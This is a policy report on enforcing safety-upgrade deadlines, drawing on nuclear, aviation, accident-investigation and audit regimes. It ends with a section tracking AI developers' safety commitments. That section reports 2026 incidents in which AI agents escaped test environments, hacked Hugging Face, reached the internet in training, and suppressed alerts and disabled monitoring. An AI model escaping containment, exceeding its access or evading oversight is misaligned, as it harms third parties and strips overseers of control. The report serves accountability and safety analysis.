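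Raising the top penalty further would achieve much less. In the working paper, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3 per cent. Their average fines were already about 13 times higher than the other group's.

These figures come from simulations, not from an experiment in which regulators dropped escalation. The estimates also assume that plants know accurately how regulators behave, and the data captured mainly large investments. Still, the main finding probably applies to nuclear upgrades, because licensees' costs also differ in ways the regulator can't observe. The dollar amounts don't apply, because a fine of a few thousand dollars might influence an investment costing several hundred thousand, but a $100 million upgrade needs a far larger threat.

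An air pollution regulator also deals with the same plant repeatedly, whereas a single nuclear deadline gives the regulator only one obvious occasion to act. The nuclear regulator can create more occasions by setting dates for the design, the contract and the delivery of equipment. It could then impose a small penalty for missing an early date and increase it with each further miss.

### What inspectors miss and who pays the auditor

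In the delay formula, p is the chance that the regulator notices a violation and then penalises it. Inspection records show only the violations that someone found. GAO reported that NRC inspections found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, but that total can't show how many the inspectors missed. A plant with many recorded violations may be unusually careless or have an unusually thorough inspector.

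Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate these explanations with data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. His models estimated how often violations occurred, allowing for some that inspectors missed and others that lasted from one inspection to the next. A plant with fewer recorded violations can have more actual ones. For example, a plant where an inspector finds 10 violations and misses half of those present has 20, while a plant where an inspector finds 12 and catches four-fifths has 15.

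This problem affects the quality of an upgrade more than its lateness. An inspector who looks only at the finished work can see that a water tank is missing, but may not notice that a fire wrap could fail sooner than it should or that a flood calculation rests on a bad assumption. The regulator usually knows already when an upgrade is late, so deterrence is weakened mainly by the low chance of a penalty.

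Regulators often rely on outside auditors to judge quality. This can go wrong if the company under review chooses and pays the auditor, as an experiment in Gujarat, India, showed. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private firms to measure their emissions three times a year. Dishonest auditors could lose their certificates. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing figures.

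In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

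Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors can't explain all of the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

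Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. It took place in one Indian state, and auditors elsewhere may be more honest. But the same conflict of interest arises wherever a licensee pays for the tests meant to show that its upgrade works. Nuclear regulators can also accept bad evidence, as the NRC did when it accepted falsified test results for the failed fire wraps at American reactors. Paying testers independently of the licensee and making surprise checks would therefore be sensible for nuclear upgrades, though these steps alone wouldn't make a late licensee finish sooner.

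A second experiment in Gujarat tested whether more inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, an organisation that runs field experiments, reports that researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and compared them with 479 others. Each plant in the first group was certain to be visited in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another visit in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits.

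*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the number of inspections roughly doubled but compliance improved only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of its two groups.

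Discretion worked well even though the regulator knew little about each plant's pollution. Better information would have made its choices even more effective, which supports combining honest audits with targeted inspections. Nuclear regulators could likewise spend less time on routine visits and more on licensees whose upgrades are late or whose evidence looks weak. Some random checks remain useful, because inspectors may trust the wrong licensees when choosing whom to target.

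More visits would do little to speed up an upgrade that everyone knows is unfinished. A plant can cut pollution quickly by using equipment it already owns, but a backup cooling system may take years to design and build. The Gujarat results are therefore more useful for verification than for reducing construction delays.

### Delays that no penalty would shorten

Some licensees delay because they can't finish sooner at any reasonable price. After an accident, a regulator may order every plant to buy similar equipment by the same date. If one factory can build 12 generators a year and 50 reactors need one each, the last reactor will wait more than four years no matter how large the fine is. Japan's shortage of construction workers and EDF's difficulties with its generators are less clear-cut examples of the same problem.

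Licensees still have some control over supply. A company that expects a heavy penalty will order earlier and may pay a supplier to expand, while one that expects an extension may order late and then blame the supplier's backlog. A regulator can reduce the problem by giving the most dangerous plants the earliest deadlines, so that they don't compete with everyone else for the same workers and parts.

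Uncertainty about the design can also justify waiting. If there is a 30 per cent chance that new research will force a licensee to redo $60 million of work, starting immediately has an expected extra cost of $18 million. Waiting a year for the results could be sensible if interim measures protect the public. The strainer programme faced this kind of uncertainty when tests revealed unexpected chemical reactions. The case for waiting gets weaker each year if nobody is doing the research that would settle the question.

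Regulators can be slow as well. In December 1986, according to GAO, the NRC had 163 unresolved generic safety issues and considered 32 of them a significant risk to the public. In fiscal years 1985 and 1986 it identified 41 new issues and resolved 32, so the backlog was growing. Licensees can't install a remedy that the regulator hasn't chosen, so penalizing them wouldn't shorten this part of the delay.

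A requirement may be a mistake. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that safety devices interact with the rest of a plant and sometimes create new dangers. For example, the phosphate that can help clog the strainers is in the building as a safety measure. A regulator that never changes its mind about a requirement will therefore sometimes force licensees to make a plant less safe.

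This is a strong argument for testing a requirement properly before imposing it and for withdrawing it if new evidence shows that it does harm, but it does little to justify missing a deadline without telling the regulator. A licensee that believes a device is dangerous can explain why and apply for an exemption, which lets the regulator correct the requirement for every other plant.

The models and the innocent explanations often both predict a missed deadline, so a regulator can't tell from lateness alone which is right. The licensee's earlier actions are better evidence. If a supplier held it up, the regulator would expect to find that it ordered on time and finished the work that didn't depend on the delivery. If it had placed no contract and commissioned no tests, a larger or more believable penalty might well have made it start sooner.

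## How to track a requirement until it is finished

A regulator can judge a licensee's reasons for being late only if someone recorded the dates of its contracts, tests and extension requests at the time. In the American fire protection programme, much of that information existed only in the files of licensees and resident inspectors. A good tracking system would put it in one public place, measure delay from the original due date and attach consequences to missing that date. Aviation regulators, accident investigators, auditors and Britain's nuclear regulator each already have parts of such a system.

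### One public entry for each requirement

Each requirement at each plant gets its own entry. The table below shows how the entry for Birch, the hypothetical plant that finished its backup pump in 2034, might have looked in January 2032.

| Field | Birch's entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Order, binding on the licensee | At Koeberg, the regulator and its critics disagreed about which dates were binding |
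| Hazard | One flood could disable both basement pumps | Readers can't tell whether a substitute deals with the danger |
| Original due date | 31 December 2029, never overwritten | California now gives 2020 as the deadline for its weakest hospital buildings, which was originally 2008 |
| Extensions | To December 2031 (late supplier), then to June 2034 (missed refuelling shutdown) | The FDA's published reasons for extensions are often too vague to check |
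| Progress | Pump ordered March 2028, delivered October 2031 | A slow supplier looks the same as a licensee that never placed an order |
| Interim measure | Portable pump and trained crew, expires December 2032 | One American plant used fire patrols for over five years instead of replacing faulty seals |
| Test for closure | Full flow for 24 hours on emergency power | A pump can count as finished before anyone has run it |
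| Verifier | Named inspector, independent of the licensee | The regulator may close the item on the licensee's word |
| Evidence | Test report, without security details | Outsiders have to write and ask, as SAFCEI did about Koeberg |

The evidence for these fields is mostly failures that happened without them, which is weaker than a trial comparing plants with and without a public record. The best example is a safety commitment from 1979 that a licensee still had not met when NRC inspectors came across it in 2007. A list sorted by age would have shown it near the top every year.

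A record is also useless if nobody updates or reads it. In March 2026, workers at Torness, a nuclear plant in Scotland run by EDF, overhauled a valve that may have contained asbestos. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR (2026), found that workers had removed suspected asbestos from a similar valve in 2024, but nobody had recorded it in the site's asbestos register. Staff also did not consistently check the register when planning maintenance. For upgrades, a regulator could prevent this by accepting requests for extensions and closure only through the public entry, and granting neither while the entry is incomplete.

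Tracking would mainly take staff time. If the NRC spent the 60 hours of a commitment audit on each of the country's roughly 95 reactors every year, it would need about 5,700 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Physical tests would add hours, but the list of open items could be short, as it was at Grand Gulf.

### Measuring delay from the original date

Suppose a regulator orders ten upgrades, all due at the end of 2030, and counts them five years later. All dates in the table are year ends.

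| Upgrade | Extensions | Latest due date | Finished | Years late | Independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2031 | 2031 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 2032 | 2032 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 2033 | 2033 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 2034 | 2034 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 2037 | Open | 5 so far | No |
| 9 | 3 | 2038 | Open | 5 so far | No |
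| 10 | 1 | 2033 | Open | 5 so far | No |

The regulator can truthfully report 90 per cent compliance. Licensees finished seven upgrades by their latest due dates, and numbers 8 and 9 are not due yet, so only number 10 is in breach. But licensees met the original due date for only three of the ten, or 30 per cent. A regulator should publish both figures, because the first shows how many licensees are obeying the law today and the second shows how often the public got the protection when the regulator first said it would.

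Seven of the ten upgrades are finished, and the other three are each five years past their original deadline. Licensees received 13 extensions. Independent inspectors have verified four of the seven finished upgrades, and only two of the ten were both finished on time and verified.

Leaving out unfinished upgrades makes the median delay look shorter, because it removes the slowest work from the calculation. The median for the seven finished upgrades is one year, but licensees took two years to finish half of all ten.

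None of these measures takes account of danger, so the regulator should use the hazard field to report the most important upgrades separately.

### Counting work that is still open

Real requirements have different due dates, which makes open items harder to count. Suppose upgrades 8 and 9 were originally due at the end of 2034, so they are one year late at the end of 2035. Nobody knows yet whether their licensees will finish them within two years of the due date. Leaving them out would put the share unfinished after two years at 38 per cent (three of eight), while assuming that both will still be open would put it at 50 per cent (five of ten).

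Survival analysis makes better use of what is known. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when many of them are still alive at the end of the study. For upgrades, it counts each open item for as long as anyone has been able to observe it:

- On the due date, licensees had finished three of the ten, so 70 per cent were unfinished.
- During the next year they finished one of the remaining seven. Six-sevenths of 70 per cent is 60 per cent.
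- Upgrades 8 and 9 now leave the calculation, because their second year hasn't happened yet. That leaves four, and licensees finished one of them in the second year. Three-quarters of 60 per cent is 45 per cent.

An estimated 45 per cent of upgrades are therefore unfinished two years after their original due date. The same method gives 15 per cent after four years, but that figure is very uncertain because only two upgrades were left to observe in the fourth year.

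The method assumes that recent items will turn out like older ones, which may be wrong if the regulator has started to require harder work. It also needs a separate category for requirements that the regulator dropped or weakened and for plants that closed. Otherwise, an upgrade at a closed plant could be counted as finished or still pending. The calculation takes almost no effort once the regulator has recorded the dates.

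### Aircraft that may not fly

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the strictest systems for enforcing deadlines. It issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, or in a part such as an engine, that probably affects others of the same design. The directive tells owners what to inspect or repair and by when. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), each flight made without meeting the directive is a separate violation of the law.

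An owner can still propose a different repair or a later date if it would provide an acceptable level of safety. The owner's usual FAA inspector may comment on the proposal, but only the manager of the office named in the directive can approve it. An owner may also get permission to fly the aircraft to a repair shop, though the FAA can attach conditions or refuse. The FAA typically publishes a draft directive for public comment, according to its *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, so owners can object to an impossible date before it becomes binding.

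The system suits aircraft particularly well. An airline can ground one aircraft and keep flying the rest, whereas stopping a reactor removes a large share of a region's electricity. The same repair often works for every aircraft of a given type, which is less true of old reactors. The FAA sets each deadline knowing that missing it will ground aircraft, so it may allow more time from the start. Meeting these deadlines therefore wouldn't prove that repairs happen quickly.

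*FAR Decoded*, a guide from the flight training company Angle of Attack, describes how the owner or operator records compliance with a Part 39 directive in the aircraft's maintenance records. Part 39 does not create a public entry for each aircraft. In 2011, according to an official notice on govinfo, some members of a working group questioned how far operators had to keep an aircraft, after a repair, in the condition that a directive required. To avoid the same dispute, a tracking record for reactors should state from the start whether the licensee must keep the upgrade working and when someone will test it again.

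### Grades from accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommends changes after accidents but can't require them. It publicly grades the response to each recommendation until it closes the recommendation. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the grades, which separate outcomes that the NRC's tables combined. A recommendation can be closed because the recipient completed an acceptable action, completed an acceptable alternative, refused to act, persuaded the board that the idea was wrong, or received a better recommendation instead. An open recommendation can be graded "unacceptable" just because progress is too slow.

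Of the four hypothetical plants, Coombe would get an acceptable-alternative grade for its trailer pump only if the pump met the original objective. Dene could get an unacceptable grade for its missing pump even though the regulator had extended the deadline. Ashby and Birch would get the same grade, although Birch finished four years later. But the NTSB's database also shows when the agency issued and closed each recommendation, so readers can work out how long each one took.

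NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* states that the board has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 were open, so the board apparently closed roughly a tenth in some other way. The 82 per cent doesn't measure how quickly the board closes recommendations, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

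Results are less impressive for recommendations to the FAA. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an investigation with journalists at Indiana University, examined 25 years of them. Nearly a quarter had ended with an unacceptable response or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The board considered the FAA's response unacceptable for about a third of the 187 still open. Some refusals may have been reasonable, since the board doesn't have to pay for what it recommends or balance it against other safety work. But outsiders can at least use the board's grades to see how often the regulator disagreed.

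Public grades put only limited pressure on the recipients of recommendations. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later and issued 50 recommendations. Six months later, its chairwoman was still publicly urging recipients to carry them out (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

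The NTSB's standard for completion also matters. After a seaplane crash in 2022 killed all ten people on board, investigators found that a small ring that locks part of the tail controls was missing. They also found that some aircraft of this type had unapproved seals, which could make the part harder to assemble correctly. The manufacturer sent every operator a message about the seals, and in April 2026 the NTSB closed its recommendation about them as adequately addressed. The message was probably all the manufacturer could do, but it doesn't prove that anyone removed the seals. For a reactor upgrade, closure should depend on the condition of the equipment.

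When judging early responses, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) grades a plan as acceptable only if the recipient provides a written timetable, and it treats 270 days of silence as unacceptable. Both rules are easy to apply, and they would expose a licensee that keeps promising to produce a schedule.

### GAO's completion rate

GAO also has to rely on persuasion. It generally checks on each open recommendation at least once a year and publishes its status. In fiscal 2025, it also sent 31 letters about the most important ones to the heads of departments and agencies. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of past recommendations, compared with a target of 80 per cent.

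The previous year's figure was 70 per cent, but agencies did not necessarily improve. In 2025 GAO began allowing five years for implementation instead of four, because it thought agencies' problems had become more complex and took longer to solve. Both figures therefore probably cover the same recommendations, made in fiscal 2020, first after four years and then after five. GAO disclosed the change, but a reader who compares only the percentages could mistake the extra year for better performance. A regulator that changes its measure should publish the old measure alongside the new one for several years.

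Small differences in wording can have a similar effect. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that, by March 2026, Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" 1,662 of the 2,148 items in GAO's work on duplicated programmes (about 77 per cent) and had fully addressed 1,538 (about 72 per cent). Giving both figures is good practice, because a half-built pump house might count as partly addressed even though it can't cool a reactor.

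### Britain's notices and attention levels

Unlike the NTSB and GAO, ONR can set binding deadlines. Its inspectors can serve an improvement notice, which requires a company to correct a breach of safety law by a set date. Failure to comply is a criminal offence. ONR often announces notices and extensions on its website. These cases mostly concern workers' safety and take months, so they are only modest evidence about large reactor upgrades.

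In September 2020 ONR served a notice on EDF because staff at Heysham 2, in north-west England, had wrongly configured some equipment that measures reactor power. ONR's *Improvement Notice extended* (2021) moved the due date to 31 July 2021. ONR said that EDF had made significant progress and needed time to show that the improvements would last, and that the delay posed no risk to safety.

The asbestos incident at Torness led to four improvement notices, two for EDF and two for its contractor, Trillium Flow Services. All were originally due on 30 June 2026. ONR's *Extensions to improvement notices following asbestos shortfalls at Torness* (2026) gave Trillium until 30 September. EDF got until 30 October to fix its controls on workers' exposure and until 27 January 2027 to produce a proper written plan of where asbestos may be. ONR had announced the notices only that June, so the original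 deadline may have left too little time for such a large job. It is unclear whether the companies met the deadlines that have since passed.

ONR's announcements have two weaknesses as a tracking record. Those for Heysham 2 and Torness give the new dates but not the old ones, so a reader has to find another document to calculate the delay. ONR also gives "progress" as a reason for nearly every extension, including those in *Short extension to Hartlepool improvement notice* (2026) and *Dounreay improvement notice extended* (2025). This explains why ONR was willing to wait, but not why the company was late. The Dounreay announcement is better in that it also confirms that suitable interim arrangements were in place.

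For broader problems, ONR places companies and sites under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. This resembles the lenient and strict groups in Harrington's model. ONR put EDF under enhanced attention for cyber security in 2022. EDF then missed its commitment to deliver a full improvement plan by the end of March 2023, and ONR moved EDF's corporate centre to significantly enhanced attention, as Computer Weekly's *Nuclear regulator raps EDF over cyber compliance* reported. EDF appointed two senior or specialist staff to deal with the problem and maintained that plant safety was not at risk.

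That response is encouraging because ONR acted on a broken promise without having to prove a breach of a binding order. But closer attention doesn't always produce quick improvement. EDF's Hartlepool plant was already under enhanced attention and had an agreed improvement plan when incidents there increased. ONR then moved it to the highest level of attention, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), which reprints a New Civil Engineer article. The plant might have done worse without the extra attention, so this case can't show whether the approach works.

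| System | If the date passes | Who can allow more time | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA airworthiness directives | Each flight is a violation | Manager of the responsible FAA office | The directive, but not a single list of compliant aircraft |
| NTSB recommendations | A worse grade | No binding date to extend | Grade, issue date and closing date |
| GAO recommendations | Further follow-up, perhaps a letter to the agency's head | No binding date to extend | Current status and overall completion rate |
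| ONR improvement notices | Possible prosecution | ONR | Many notices and extensions, with brief reasons |
| ONR attention levels | Possible move to a higher level | ONR | Levels discussed in ONR's annual report |

### Making the dates matter

The most effective addition to a tracking record is a consequence for unfinished work that the regulator sets in advance. Airworthiness directives work this way, as did the Swedish and Japanese rules that stopped reactors without the required upgrades. Where a country badly needs the reactor, the automatic consequence could be a mid-level sanction, such as a daily fine, instead of a shutdown.

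Extensions need a published reason and approval from someone senior to the official who deals with the licensee every day. The FAA's rule requires senior approval, and ONR's announcements provide a weak form of published reason. A useful reason would cover what caused the delay, when the licensee first knew about it and what it did to catch up. A regulator could let a senior manager approve the first extension but require its commissioners to vote publicly on any others. This would make someone answerable for the decision, although it would take up the commissioners' time and wouldn't guarantee strictness. Japan's commissioners refused extra time in 2019 but granted it in 2026.

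Interim measures should expire on a fixed date, because temporary arrangements easily become permanent, as the NRC found with fire patrols. When the date arrives, the regulator should have to renew the measure, strengthen it or restrict the plant. If it does nothing, the restriction should apply automatically. Otherwise, the plant could operate with neither the upgrade nor the interim measure.

The type of interim measure also affects the licensee's incentives. After the Torness incident, EDF voluntarily stopped its maintenance team from removing asbestos until it complied with the notices. Stopping the work protects workers and inconveniences EDF, so EDF has a reason to comply. A cheap patrol that lets a plant operate normally gives the licensee much less reason to hurry.

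Requiring licensees to set aside money for upgrades could remove some of the financial benefit of delay. The licensee in the earlier $100 million example would lose most of its saving from delay if it had to pay the full cost into an independently managed fund when the regulator issued the order, and could withdraw money only as inspectors verified each stage. American licensees already set aside money to dismantle their reactors, so administering such a fund is manageable. But none of the upgrade programmes in the earlier sections tested one, and it could strain a small company's finances or lead companies to pass costs on to customers.

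Finally, someone outside the regulator should check the record. The NRC's inspector general and GAO revealed the gaps in the NRC's records. NTSB grades provide a similar outside check on the FAA, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard that the NTSB closed as unacceptable. A reviewer could take a random sample of closed upgrades each year, visit the plants and publish how many it would have closed itself. Reviewers usually can't force a regulator to change, so they are most useful when a legislature or court pays attention.

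### Objections to tracking

One valid objection to tracking is that officials and licensees may concentrate on completing forms. Trillium had logs, but it received one of its notices for failing to monitor how workers closed them out. The best protection is a closure test that someone can fail, such as running the pump for a day, along with surprise checks like those that improved audits in Gujarat. Adding more fields to the record would probably make the problem worse.

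Security is a better reason for withholding design details than for withholding dates. Japan keeps much of the design of its backup facilities secret but publishes when each one was finished. ONR likewise disclosed that EDF had missed a cyber security deadline but did not publish the plan or the weaknesses. Regulators can still be more secretive than necessary. ONR released 11 heavily redacted files about cracking in the Torness reactors only after a freedom of information request from the news site The Ferret, which reported on them in *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*. The files showed that ONR had held 23 meetings with EDF in a year and formally demanded action. ONR could presumably have announced both without helping an attacker.

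Secrecy prevents the public from judging whether an upgrade is any good. A reviewer with security clearance can instead examine the full record, judge the upgrade and report privately to legislators. GAO already briefs congressional committees orally on highly classified weapons programmes, including their schedules.

Rigid deadlines could also lead to bad work. A licensee facing a shutdown may accept a poor weld to meet the date, even though it would be better to finish late with equipment that works. This is a strong argument against a system with no extensions, but a regulator can combine a severe consequence with a way to ask for more time, as the FAA's rule does. Intermediate deadlines would also expose problems while there is still time to deal with them. And if the licensee must pass an independent test before closure, it gains little by rushing.

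The hardest problem is that a regulator can improve its figures by asking for less. If only 30 per cent of upgrades finish on time, it can raise that figure by setting later deadlines from the start, choosing easier upgrades or sending requests that don't count as requirements. GAO has the same incentive, because it judges itself partly by how many of its recommendations agencies implement. It also reports how many new recommendations it makes, which was 1,833 in fiscal 2025. That count would show whether GAO was making fewer recommendations, but not whether it was making easier ones.

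The tracking record can expose some of this if it preserves the original wording of each requirement and lists any later weakening as a separate outcome. Congress similarly requires the NTSB to review its open recommendations at least every five years and give reasons for updating, closing or reissuing each one, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1116*, a summary of the statute. But a completion rate can't include upgrades the regulator never demanded, so the outside reviewer should also look at hazards the regulator knew about and decided not to address, such as the recalculated floods and earthquakes that the NRC left out of its post-Fukushima rule.

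## What AI developers were required or promised to do, and what was done

A public entry for an upgrade needs a written requirement, a due date and a test that someone can fail. Most safety measures that AI developers have promised lack at least one of these. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. None of them needs an operating licence like a nuclear plant's, so for years their safety measures were almost entirely voluntary. Their promises resemble a nuclear licensee's commitments, except that no regulator receives them.

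Binding law is much newer. The European Union could not enforce its rules for these models until August 2026, and the main American laws come from individual states.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

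In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met.

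The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done something. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, so the 17 per cent score probably understates what they do. Some commitments were also poorly suited to companies that mostly don't develop models. But the scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of their work, and a company may have been doing that work before it made any commitment. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they completed.

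Twenty companies made a second set of promises in connection with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies had not published one, including all three Chinese companies it names.

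Sixty per cent is a low completion rate for publishing a document, which is far easier than building a water tank. The count also can't show whether the twelve developers that published frameworks follow them. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), outsiders often can't tell. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

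### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

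Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, because one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival soon builds the same thing. But Anthropic also had competitors when it first made the pledge in 2023. A promise to pause only when ahead is also much harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic judges the size of its own lead.

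Anthropic could make the revision because it had the power to change its own duty. An American nuclear licensee can likewise change a commitment, but not an order. A count based only on Anthropic's current policy would not record the old pledge as broken, weakened or late.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so that promise has the same weakness.

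### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had entered places they shouldn't have. The companies then promised corrective measures, which are the closest equivalent in AI to the upgrades that nuclear regulators required after accidents, although the companies chose these measures themselves.

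OpenAI announced many of its changes on 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company had paused some work in which models could run code or use the internet, and had introduced stricter isolation for its models, continuous security testing and a new monitoring system. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main policy on dangerous capabilities, much of which dated from 2023.

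The monitoring system had the clearest target. OpenAI designed it to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". A late alert would miss that target, but an escape the system never detected would not, because the 30 minutes are counted from detection.

OpenAI later published stronger evidence, described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the July activity with the new safeguards in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. However, engineers already knew what had happened in July, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

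In a new incident in September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. By OpenAI's account, the monitoring worked. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the incident also shows that OpenAI's isolation of its models still had a gap about a month after the company announced stricter controls.

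In early October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A nuclear regulator that learned a safety system could be disabled in this way would probably reopen the item, even if the system had passed an earlier test.

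OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the company's account of its progress on 18 November. It had rebuilt its research systems to cut training computers off from the internet, and its teams were using its strongest models to try to break out. It was monitoring "most" settings in which people use its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools, but the post gives no date for covering the rest. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the company's safety decisions, but neither is independent of OpenAI.

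The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, saying that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

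These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay profitable work without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence that the safety work was finished properly, because OpenAI set the standard, judged whether it had met that standard, and decided when to resume.

OpenAI also promised to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, and OpenAI decides which cases are complex. It later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. Many of those cases may still have been under investigation, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its deadlines.

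Anthropic announced its own corrective measures in August. It is unclear whether the company set a test for when they would be complete, or whether anyone outside it checked the results.

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Completion test | Who checked | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: isolate models during training | No published pass mark | OpenAI's own teams | Model reached the internet in September, systems rebuilt by 18 November |
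| 18 August | OpenAI: monitor advanced models that use tools | Alert within 30 minutes of detection | OpenAI | All internal uses with tools covered by 18 November, but only "most" settings overall |
| 18 August | OpenAI: rewrite its Preparedness Framework | Publication | Anyone can check | Unclear |
| Unclear | OpenAI: disclose incidents promptly | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | OpenAI classifies each case | First six published, full number of incidents not public |
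| August | Anthropic: corrective measures | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| September | Anthropic: embed outside evaluators | Employee-level access | Unclear | Unclear |
| 12 September | OpenAI: match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | Employee-level access | The evaluators can describe their limits | Four pilots agreed by 16 November, with narrower access |

### The outside evaluators

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could in principle fill the gaps in the fourth column of the table. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Neither pledge came with a well-known completion date.

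Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a weakness an attacker could use, but much less so if a company could use it to delay an embarrassing conclusion about work it had claimed was finished.

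On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine the monitoring of models and their alignment (how far they do what their developers intend). It will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

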